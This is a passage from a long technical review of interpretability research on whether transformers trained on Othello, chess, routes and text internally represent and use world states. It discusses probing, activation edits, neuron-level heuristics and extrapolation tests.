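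| Edit | Method | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board | Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board | Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner | Added vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Added vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
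| Edit after move 30 | Added vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

If the network always derived legal moves from the board, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found cases, starting around the middle of the game, where the correct moves appeared first, and these became more common towards the end. The same thing happened when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. So the network seems to have another way of finding legal moves late in the game, perhaps a simpler one that works when few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board still changes its late-game predictions, so it still uses the board as well.

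There might also be a second copy of the board that these edits miss. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for one by deleting the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and training a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper presents as evidence that no second copy exists. The 33% is odd because always answering "empty" should be right about half the time, unless the test weights the three answers equally. Either way, a linear probe would not detect a nonlinear copy.

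### Where the edits work

Editing the board representation can fail at layers where a probe reads it accurately. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, took two possible continuations of the same game and edited the activations for one so that a linear probe read the board of the other. They checked whether the move scores came to resemble those for the other continuation. Edits at a single layer worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers, where probe accuracy was close to its peak, they had almost no effect, probably because too few layers remain to work out new moves from the edited board.

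Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read roughly 90% of the board's squares from it. But editing the network's representation of the board did not change its moves as predicted, so the information was present but not used. This is less surprising given that a one-layer network has no later layer to read the board. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer gave results similar to the full-sized one.

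In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin tested a wider range of edits than the original study, which had only swapped the colour of one disc at a time. In Nanda's first experiments, newly legal moves had received lower probabilities than moves that were legal both before and after the edit. Baldwin trained a new copy of the network and got nearly perfect results in individual examples, including one type of edit that directly contradicts the move list by placing a disc on a square where nobody had played.

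He also replaced the whole board. He ran the probe in reverse to compute the 512 activations for a board from a different game, then overwrote the residual stream at the latest position with them. The network still mostly separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones. In about 28,000 trials, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5.

Other edits had side effects. When Baldwin flipped the disc on the corner square A1, the disc on the diagonally adjacent square B2 flipped too, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The network then gave a low probability to a move that was legal on the intended board but illegal with B2 also flipped. He concluded that flipping ten or more discs by adding separate vectors was infeasible.

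Baldwin had less success editing a network trained on games in which each player usually chose the legal move nearest a favourite corner. A probe could identify the corner with 99% accuracy, but 93% was possible even on a network that had never seen such players, because the discs pile up in one corner. Adding the direction for a new corner sometimes changed the network's top move, but it never removed the old preference, and it scrambled the network's representation of the board.

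More recent work partly overcomes the limit on the number of squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that the 192 directions of the linear probe (three for each of 64 squares) come from a smaller set of shared parts. Their probe computes a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ from the activations and scores the claim that square $s$ is in state $c$ as

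$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\,\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{f}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_s$ is a list of 52 numbers for the square, and $\mathbf{f}_c$ is a list of two numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty". This probe is 99% accurate with a little over half as many parameters as the linear one. The lists for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which may be why Baldwin's edit to one square also affected its neighbour.

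With either kind of probe, Lee and colleagues could edit several squares together with almost no errors. But they tried every combination of ten strengths per square, separately for each test case. This shows that a suitable combination exists, but not that one setting works in general. The number of combinations grows tenfold with each extra square, so the experiment is very unlikely to have covered the ten or more squares that Baldwin had in mind.

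### Other networks and other rules

Most of these experiments used Othello-GPT itself or close copies. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the same game data. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

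Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal representations by learning a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measuring how similar the results were. The scores ranged from about 69 to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a learned board than earlier studies had given. That assessment seems too generous. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 27 to 38% of the time. The models therefore cannot have shared a reliable method for finding legal moves, and what they shared might have been something as simple as the move number. The study also changed no activations, so it cannot show whether the models use a board representation to choose moves.

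In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) intervened on networks trained on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. They trained a separate linear probe for each game and found that editing the network's board representation in one game with the other game's probe worked almost as well as using the matching probe.

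How much this proves depends on how similar the two probes were. For the first variant, their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical, so the edits were bound to give nearly the same result. The second variant is more informative because the similarity was about 0.67. But a vector from the wrong probe still moves the activations about two-thirds as far in the right direction as one from the correct probe, and Chawla and colleagues applied strong edits at all eight layers, which they acknowledge may be excessive. The experiment shows that the two games' codes overlap enough to be interchangeable for editing, but not that they are the same.

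They also tested a version of Othello with the usual rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of directions looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. Applying one such rotation to the activations partway through an ordinary game, at any layer but the last, made the network predict the right moves in the scrambled version. This is good evidence that the network's encoding of the board does not depend on the names of the squares, though they trained each network only once and used a single architecture.

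### What counts as a world model

Whether all this amounts to a "world model" depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose one that experimenters can test. Let $w$ be a state of the world, in this case a game in progress, and let $\alpha(w)$ be what the network receives, the list of moves. Let $f_1$ be the part of the network that turns this input into activations, and $f_2$ the part that turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, for which

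$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simple description of the world, such as the contents of the 64 squares. In other words, reading the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. The equality only has to hold approximately, and at 99% accuracy Othello-GPT meets this condition easily.

The definition adds further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Disc ownership meets this condition, but which squares are empty does not, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output. Othello-GPT's board representation meets this condition, since different boards can have the same legal moves.

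A world model is *causal* if it predicts some aspect of the output, and the edits are the evidence for that. The definition splits the network at one point, but the most successful edits change several layers. The paper addresses this mismatch by treating each layer as a separate split, and it notes that single-layer edits had some effect even in the original study. The strictest condition, *causal completeness*, requires the board alone to determine the output. Othello-GPT does not meet it, and the paper cites the network as an example of a world model mixed with unreliable shortcuts.

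The first two of the four claims hold for Othello-GPT, and a wide range of edits provides good evidence that the network uses its board representation. The third holds only in part. The predicted moves follow the edited board, but this does not show how the network works out the board, and late in the game it sometimes settles on a move before it has done so. On range, the best results come from the network trained on random games, and the one trained on expert play represents the board less accurately.

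Some researchers require more of a world model than this definition requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. The experimenters gave them small datasets whose labels depended only on the board, and checked whether their answers on other games did too. On a measure of whether different boards got different answers, the transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.62 out of 1, while one that started from random weights scored 0.84. On a measure of whether identical boards got identical answers, both scored about 0.70. Learning Othello had not made the transformer more likely to use the board.

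In a further test, they retrained networks of another design, called Mamba, to output the board itself. The boards were often wrong, but frequently had the same legal moves as the correct ones, as if the networks had recovered only as much of the board as the original task required. The paper gives the networks' rate of legal predictions before this retraining as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. Its results count against assuming that a network with a readable, working board will use it on other tasks. They do not conflict with the results of editing Othello-GPT, which concern how a trained network does the task it was trained for.

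## How does Othello-GPT work out the board?

Saying that Othello-GPT keeps a board suggests that it starts from the opening position and updates the board one move at a time, placing each disc and flipping the trapped ones, as a player with a real board would. The edits cannot confirm this, because they would work equally well however the network arrived at the board. The network's structure also gives a reason to doubt it.

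### Why the network cannot replay the game

Replaying a game means computing each board from the one before. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write this kind of task as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In Othello, $s_t$ is the board after move $t$, $x_t$ is the move, and $f$ is the rule for placing and flipping discs. A transformer layer can use only what shallower layers have computed, at the current position or earlier ones. If the board after move 10 is complete at layer 5, the computation for move 11 can't use it before layer 6. Let $d(t)$ be the layer at which the board after move $t$ is complete. Then $d(t) \ge d(t-1) + 1$, so the board is complete at least one layer deeper after each move. Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board this way through a game of up to 60 moves.

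*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) predicts that if a network replays a sequence by updating its state one step per layer, a probe at layer $l$ can read only the first $l$ of $T$ states. For Othello-GPT, that would be about 8% of the boards in a full game after five layers. But by then the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reads over 99% of squares, so the network must handle many moves in parallel.

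*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the hardest state-tracking problems, which include following a chess game in certain notations. This limit concerns sequences of unlimited length, and an Othello game ends after at most 60 moves, so it doesn't rule out an exact method in eight layers, although that method couldn't be a replay. Mozer and colleagues note that some problems have a shortcut, a function that computes the current state directly from the whole list of moves.

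The list of moves directly shows which squares of the Othello board are occupied. Who owns each disc is harder to work out because discs get flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how accurately a classifier could predict the board without information about flips, giving it only whether someone had played on a square, which player, and how long ago. It was right about 81% of the time over all squares, but only 65% on occupied ones. A linear probe on the network's activations reached 99% over all squares, so the network must work out flips somehow.

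### A rule about A4

In 2024, a group of student researchers concluded that Othello-GPT had probably learned a "bag of heuristics" for working out the board, a large collection of local rules that are usually but not always right. In layer 0, the first of eight layers, they found one attention head that marks the square played one move ago as occupied and another that does the same for the square played two moves ago. They suspected that other heads cover earlier moves.

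For ownership, they followed a single case in detail. One of their working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from a position where the probe's reading of square C4 changes from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. Much of the change comes from one MLP neuron in layer 1, which follows this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". (D4 is one of the four central squares, which are never empty, so the rule has no need to check it.)

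This guess is reasonable because a disc on A4 must have trapped at least one other disc, and it could have done so along the line through B4, C4 and D4. But it might instead have trapped discs along the edge or on a diagonal, in which case B4 or C4 may still belong to the player about to move.

The note checks the rule against 50 games. In 13 of them, playing A4 left B4 or C4 either empty or in the hands of the player about to move:

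- In six games, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed silent, as the rule requires. In five of these, B4 was the empty square, and a neuron in layer 0 suppressed the first one. Three attention heads switch off this suppressing neuron if B4 appears earlier in the list of moves.
- In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one of them was "mine". The neuron fired anyway and pushed the board representation in the wrong direction. Later processing corrected the error, and the probe read the right owner by layer 4 at the latest.

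The rule is wrong in 7 of the 44 games where its conditions hold. It also accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change at C4 in the original example. Two other neurons that push several squares in the same line towards "theirs" account for much of the rest. The group inferred that the network builds the whole board from many rules of this kind, based on this case and on how the probe's readings rise and fall across the early layers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one well-documented rule, and the group said they could not exclude a single concise algorithm working alongside the rules.

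### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence for local rules is much broader in the second half of the task, where the network has worked out the board and must find the legal moves. The group looked for MLP neurons that are active exactly when a certain pattern makes a particular square legal, such as an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own.

A neuron's F1 score is 1 only if the neuron fires on every board with one of its patterns and on no others. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 that scored above 0.99 covered 75% of them.

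The group tested whether the model uses these neurons by ablating them on games that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the target square by an average of 1.5% and changed that of every other square by an average of 0.03%, so the effect was specific but small. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the target square by an average of 15%. The group's explanation is that the neurons in this layer keep the probability of any legal move from getting too high, because all legal moves are equally likely in random games.

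The effect may be small partly because several neurons respond to the same pattern, so the others still promote the move when one is removed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* therefore removes them together. For each neuron, it trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activation. With at most four questions on any path, the trees explain more than 70% of the variation in activation ($R^2 > 0.7$) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

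The team then replaced the outputs of the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network's predictions stayed accurate, whereas setting the same neurons to their average values made accuracy drop sharply. This tests whether the trees correctly describe what the neurons compute, which ablation alone does not.

They also chose two patterns for each square that make it legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set to zero every neuron whose tree responds to the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the second one was, as a control. The results were clearer for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block:

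| Effect on the legal move | All 60 squares: pattern | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: pattern | 48 outer squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The tenfold difference in the bottom row, 7.7% against 0.76%, is good evidence that the neurons respond to the patterns their trees describe. It is also the most favorable comparison, since the average fall in probability was only about twice as large as in the control. In nearly two-thirds of cases on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even with every neuron known to detect its pattern removed. The paper accepts that the network has other ways of finding these moves.

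The trees worked best in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses the board state to work out legal moves. They worked less well in the earlier layers, where it computes the board state, so they provide little evidence about flips.

### How discs change hands

Maar studied flips directly in 2025 and got a result that fits the heuristics account less well. Most attention heads in Othello-GPT attend mainly to moves by one side, either the player about to move or the opponent, and they weight earlier moves in almost the same way in every game. Maar proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from the network's partly computed boards at earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped that disc. The result would approximate the previous board, so the MLP neurons would only have to add the latest move.

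Copying avoids the depth problem because it doesn't require the earlier boards to be complete. In one of Maar's examples, the network had the wrong colour for the disc on D3 after move 18. At the next move, a head in layer 1 drew on move 16, when the disc had last flipped, and the network then had the right colour. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had described something similar in a single position, where attention heads combined a board computed earlier with the update from the current move.

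Maar's simplified version of the copying predicted the board reading after an attention layer for 82% of occupied squares, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and region of the board. He calls it a rough approximation. Unlike the A4 rule, it is one procedure for every square, although different heads handle different regions.

Maar next tried to explain the flips. He found neurons whose weights looked just like flipping rules. Under such a rule, if a given square is "yours" and a certain number of "mine" discs lie in a line between it and the new disc, those "mine" discs flip. In the two cases he traced, a single neuron of this kind seemed to cause the flip. He then sorted neurons by rule and, for each move, kept only the neurons in a layer whose rules applied, replacing the others with their averages. If the rules were right, the remaining neurons should have produced the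 correct flips. They did no better than having no working neurons, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that the test left much of the layer intact.

Maar treats this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules. He tested only one family of rules, checked his code thoroughly on only one example, and says a bug is possible. The test was also strict, because it required the labelled neurons to be sufficient alone. The A4 neuron would probably have failed it too, given how little of the change at C4 it explains. Still, the general test did not confirm the flipping neurons' apparent role, despite their readable weights and the two worked examples that supported it.

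### Do local rules count against a world model?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, thinks the network's heuristics count against its having a world model. She accepts that the network uses its board representation, after she and her colleagues tried and failed to disprove it. But she expects a world model to also be abstract, meaning compressed and easy to adapt. She compares the heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used to predict the planets' movements without a simple account of them. A network that relies on such rules could not, for example, switch to a 10-by-10 board.

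The example is weaker than it looks, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and could not take in a game on a larger board however it computed the smaller one. A large number of local rules also doesn't necessarily mean a lack of abstraction. A program for finding legal moves might need only a few lines to check each square, in each direction, for a line of the opponent's discs with one's own at the end. If separate hardware ran the check for every square and direction in parallel, the program would look like hundreds of unrelated local checks. The neurons that detect legal-move patterns could be running such a program in parallel.

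The A4 rule is harder to explain in this way because it is sometimes wrong and the student group found that it does not carry over to other parts of the board. A useful test would be to look for matching neurons at the mirror images of A4, where the same guess is equally good. If the network had them throughout, a short description could generate the whole list, so it would be wrong to call the list a "bag".

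Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This trend doesn't show which method the model uses, because we would expect it from fallible rules, but a general copying procedure that tracks the flips less and less accurately could also produce it.

I think the local rules count mainly against the third of the four claims, about how the network computes the board, and don't undermine the first two. They may help explain why edits work on boards that no legal game can reach, since a neuron that checks one line of squares is unaffected by whether the rest of the position is possible.

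Under Mitchell's definition, the rules do make Othello-GPT a poorer example of a world model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, suggest asking instead how a network models its world, which can involve several mechanisms of uneven quality. For Othello-GPT, the answer so far is detailed for legal moves but sketchy for flips.

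## Do other networks use the world that can be decoded from them?

The best evidence for Othello-GPT's board comes from random games, where the next move depends only on the rules. Human chess games are a harder case, because the network also has to predict which legal move a person will choose. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and were trained only to predict the next character. At least 99.6% of their moves were legal. A linear probe on the larger network, choosing among 13 possibilities for each square, got 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% on a network with random weights.

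To test whether the network uses the decoded board, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream at several layers. The game text still implied that the piece was there. Across 5,000 positions, the share of moves that would be legal without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0% in the larger network and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller one.

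Just discouraging the planned move would also raise this score, since most other moves are legal with or without the piece. But Karvonen also scored the same moves on the real board, where only 85.4% of the larger network's moves were legal. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the square the piece had occupied, which is good evidence that the later layers treated that square as empty.

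The networks also represent the players' skill, which is not shown on the board. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network scored 16.7% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, but adding a direction for high skill raised this to 43.2%. According to Karvonen, the network predicts weak moves after a random opening because the opening looks like the work of weak players.

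### A probe on the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a very different conclusion about chess. They trained 24 12-layer transformers, using six collections of random, engine or human games and four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Even so, if errors were independent, a network with 99.75% accuracy would make an illegal move in about 14% of games in which it made 60 moves.

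They then had an adversary play White against each network. Given the game so far, $s$, the strongest adversary considers every legal move $a$ and picks the one after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply $b$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal after } a} M(b \mid s, a)$$

This adversary succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. The network trained on Lichess games in the usual way failed in about 39% of games, but this rose to 86% after 60 random opening moves. These figures include cases where the network wrongly predicted the end of the game, but all 24 networks also made illegal moves. The main findings held for another 24 networks of a different design.

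This is strong evidence about range, the fourth claim, because none of the networks follows the rules in every legal game. Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board decoded by their probe has little causal role in choosing moves. That conclusion is much less secure, because the probe is applied only to the last layer.

Let $x$ be the activations after that layer. The network multiplies $x$ by a matrix $U$ to score the next token, and the probe multiplies the same $x$ by a matrix $P$ to score the contents of the squares. The gradients, which show how each error changes as $x$ changes, are

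$$g_{\text{move}} = U^\top (p - y), \qquad g_{\text{board}} = P^\top (q - b)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the predicted probabilities and $y$ and $b$ mark the correct answers. The average cosine distance between the two gradients was between 0.966 and 1, where 1 means a right angle. (An average can also come out near 1 because positive and negative values cancel.)

The gradients will be at right angles whenever $U$ and $P$ read different directions. We would expect this even in a network that relied completely on the board, if its middle layers used the board to choose a move and then wrote the move into separate directions. The last layer's representation of the board would then be left over from earlier processing.

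Karvonen's results suggest that this is what happens. In the 8-layer network, where 41.0% of moves counted as legal with no edit, editing a single layer gave these results:

| Layer edited | Moves legal without the piece | Change from no edit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
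| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing the last layer did almost nothing, but the same kind of edit three layers earlier worked well. Edits to the first two layers scored below 41.0%, probably because a strong edit that early disrupts everything computed afterwards. Anyone who tested only the last layer would have concluded that this network does not use its board. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello-GPT.

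Balogh and Jelasity also have evidence that does not depend on gradients. One of their adversaries chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. Against the 12 networks trained on random games, it did worse overall than an adversary that moved at random. But their breakdown by type of error shows that it forced illegal moves more often against 11 of the 12, although one of those differences was tiny.

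Stronger evidence comes from the networks trained on the largest collections, where at least 80% of the illegal moves this adversary forced were also illegal on the probe's board. In those cases, the networks broke the rules even though their activations contained enough information about the board to rule the move out. They may not use the board, or they may use it but misapply a rule. The second explanation is plausible because common errors included choosing a piece that could not legally move, for example because it was blocked or the player had to answer a check. The direct test would be to edit the middle layers of these networks, as Karvonen did.

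### Places and dates

Language models learn from text about the real world, so researchers have also looked for representations of place and time in them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations at the end of each name. The probes' $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always giving the average, was 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world, depending on model size, and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died.

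Gurnee and Tegmark also pointed out that a probe could do well even if the activations recorded only which country a place is in, because it could learn each country's average coordinates. To check this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. In the largest model, the error on the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a map.

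Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this decoding works without a language model, using static word vectors. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it in text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. The vectors contain many indirect clues. For example, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of western places to words such as "purdue", the name of an American university.

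An average of word vectors cannot tell apart two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors trained separately for each Wikipedia article, so that the probe received the right place from the start. The table compares the two kinds of vector with two language models on the same places, with latitude first and longitude second:

| Source of the numbers | $R^2$ | Correlation within countries | Median error |
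|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia on $R^2$ although their typical error is twice as large, so $R^2$ is a poor measure of a map's accuracy. Knowing only the correct country would give an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Within countries, even Llama-2-7B gets the order of places only roughly right. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every source did worse than always guessing the average of the held-out coordinates.

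Locations can clearly be decoded more accurately from Llama-2 than from word vectors, but high decoding accuracy doesn't show that the model has a map. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack one, and leaves causal evidence out of the comparison. Showing that the information comes from word associations also wouldn't show whether the model uses it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since fitted curved structures for time and space to Llama-2-7B's activations, but this is also decoding evidence.

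Gurnee and Tegmark do have some causal evidence. They studied a single MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B whose input tracks the release dates of artworks. They gave the model prompts saying that a work "was written in 19", fixed the neuron at a range of values, and recorded which digit the model predicted next. The predicted decade changed for all three works they show, a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that later layers respond to the neuron, and a comparison with word vectors cannot undermine it. But the experiment steers the model on only three famous works, and a neuron that simply promoted certain digits would produce the same result without representing a timeline.

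A sharper test would distinguish a model that represents where towns are from one that represents only which country they are in. Researchers could shift a town's activations slightly along the probe's latitude direction and ask the model whether that town is farther north than another in the same country. If the model represented only the country, a small shift should not change the answer systematically.

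A probe can also do the work that people credit to the network. In November 2026, Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover where every object is after each sentence of simple stories, in which people walk between rooms and pick things up or drop them. The decoder predicts each person's location and each object's holder, then applies a fixed rule. If $O_t$ is an object's location after sentence $t$, $H_t$ is its holder, and $P_t(h)$ is the location of person $h$, the rule is

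$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_t(H_t) & \text{if someone holds the object} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

With activations from the middle of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the decoder was right 98.1% of the time. As a control, Liu replaced the activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before any processing, and the decoder was right 98.5% of the time. The decoder itself carries information from one sentence to the next, so it needs only the content of the current sentence from the model.

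A linear probe with no memory of its own, predicting the object's location from one sentence's activations, was right only 42.0% of the time. The probe used only the activations at each sentence's final punctuation mark, so Qwen might still keep track of the objects and store their locations elsewhere.

### Testing by extrapolation

Researchers can also test a network without changing its activations, by looking for situations in which a faulty world model would produce errors. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Nearly all of the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

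Predicting legal next steps can be very weak evidence that a network tracks the state of the world. In their modified Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Different positions can allow the same next moves, so telling them apart may require looking many moves ahead.

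Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they reach different states, it should accept the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The team also added detours by replacing some of the network's proposed steps with random legal ones. They ran the same tests on two of the original Othello networks:

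| Training data | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid sequences with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

A perfect world model would score 1 or 100% throughout. The networks trained on shortest routes fail badly, but the tests use wandering routes unlike anything in their training data, so the failure mainly reflects how far they generalize beyond that data. That explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted its routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Yet the same network produced valid routes 97% of the time when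 random turns replaced half of its own. The test of whether a network treats the same state alike is strict, since a single discrepancy among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure.

The results for random Othello agree with the editing experiments. The score of 0.00 for championship Othello is harder to interpret, because in games between people the next move can depend on more than the board. Karvonen's chess networks estimate how strong the players are from their earlier moves, so they could correctly make different predictions for the same position reached in two ways. A network that represents the board perfectly could therefore fail this test, but that would not explain why the championship network produced valid games only 5% of the time with 10% detours.

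In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, three of the same researchers tested what a network does when it has to learn a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced five unrelated formulas for five samples of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

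The comparison is not quite fair, because an orbit says very little about the mass of the planet. For a planet of mass $m$ and a star of mass $M$, Newton's laws give

$$m a = \frac{G M m}{r^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{G M}{r^2}$$

The planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration $a$, but the force on the planet still depends on that mass. A heavy planet makes its star wobble, but Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (AU), and the positions given to the network were rounded to about 0.014 AU. Even a network that had learned Newton's laws perfectly could therefore struggle to give the force on an unfamiliar planet.

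This objection does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which the network could work out from the positions. It also does not explain why the network predicted forces poorly in our own solar system, where the training examples could have taught it how the force on each planet varies. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law to the new task, but the strange formulas make its failure look worse than it was.

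Interventions test whether a network uses a particular representation for the task it already does. Extrapolation tests check whether the network's behaviour as a whole is consistent with one underlying state, and whether the network relies on that state when it learns something new. Extrapolation tests don't require choosing a layer or probe, but they can't locate the cause of a failure.

The earlier results on Othello suggest that a network can pass one kind of test and fail the other. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* compared pairs of different boards to find out what Othello networks rely on in new tasks instead of the board. In all five network designs tested, a network was more likely to give two boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves. The networks had been trained only to predict moves, so distinguishing such boards was useful only when the difference would matter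 later in the game.

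## Does a chess network look ahead, and does that decide its move?

The chess networks discussed so far had to work out the board from a list of moves. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess engine that plays far better, receives the board as input. It normally combines a neural network with an external search program that explores many continuations before each move. The network can also play alone, processing the current position once and giving each legal move a probability. A bot that plays this way has reached a Lichess rating above 2600, far above those of most amateurs.

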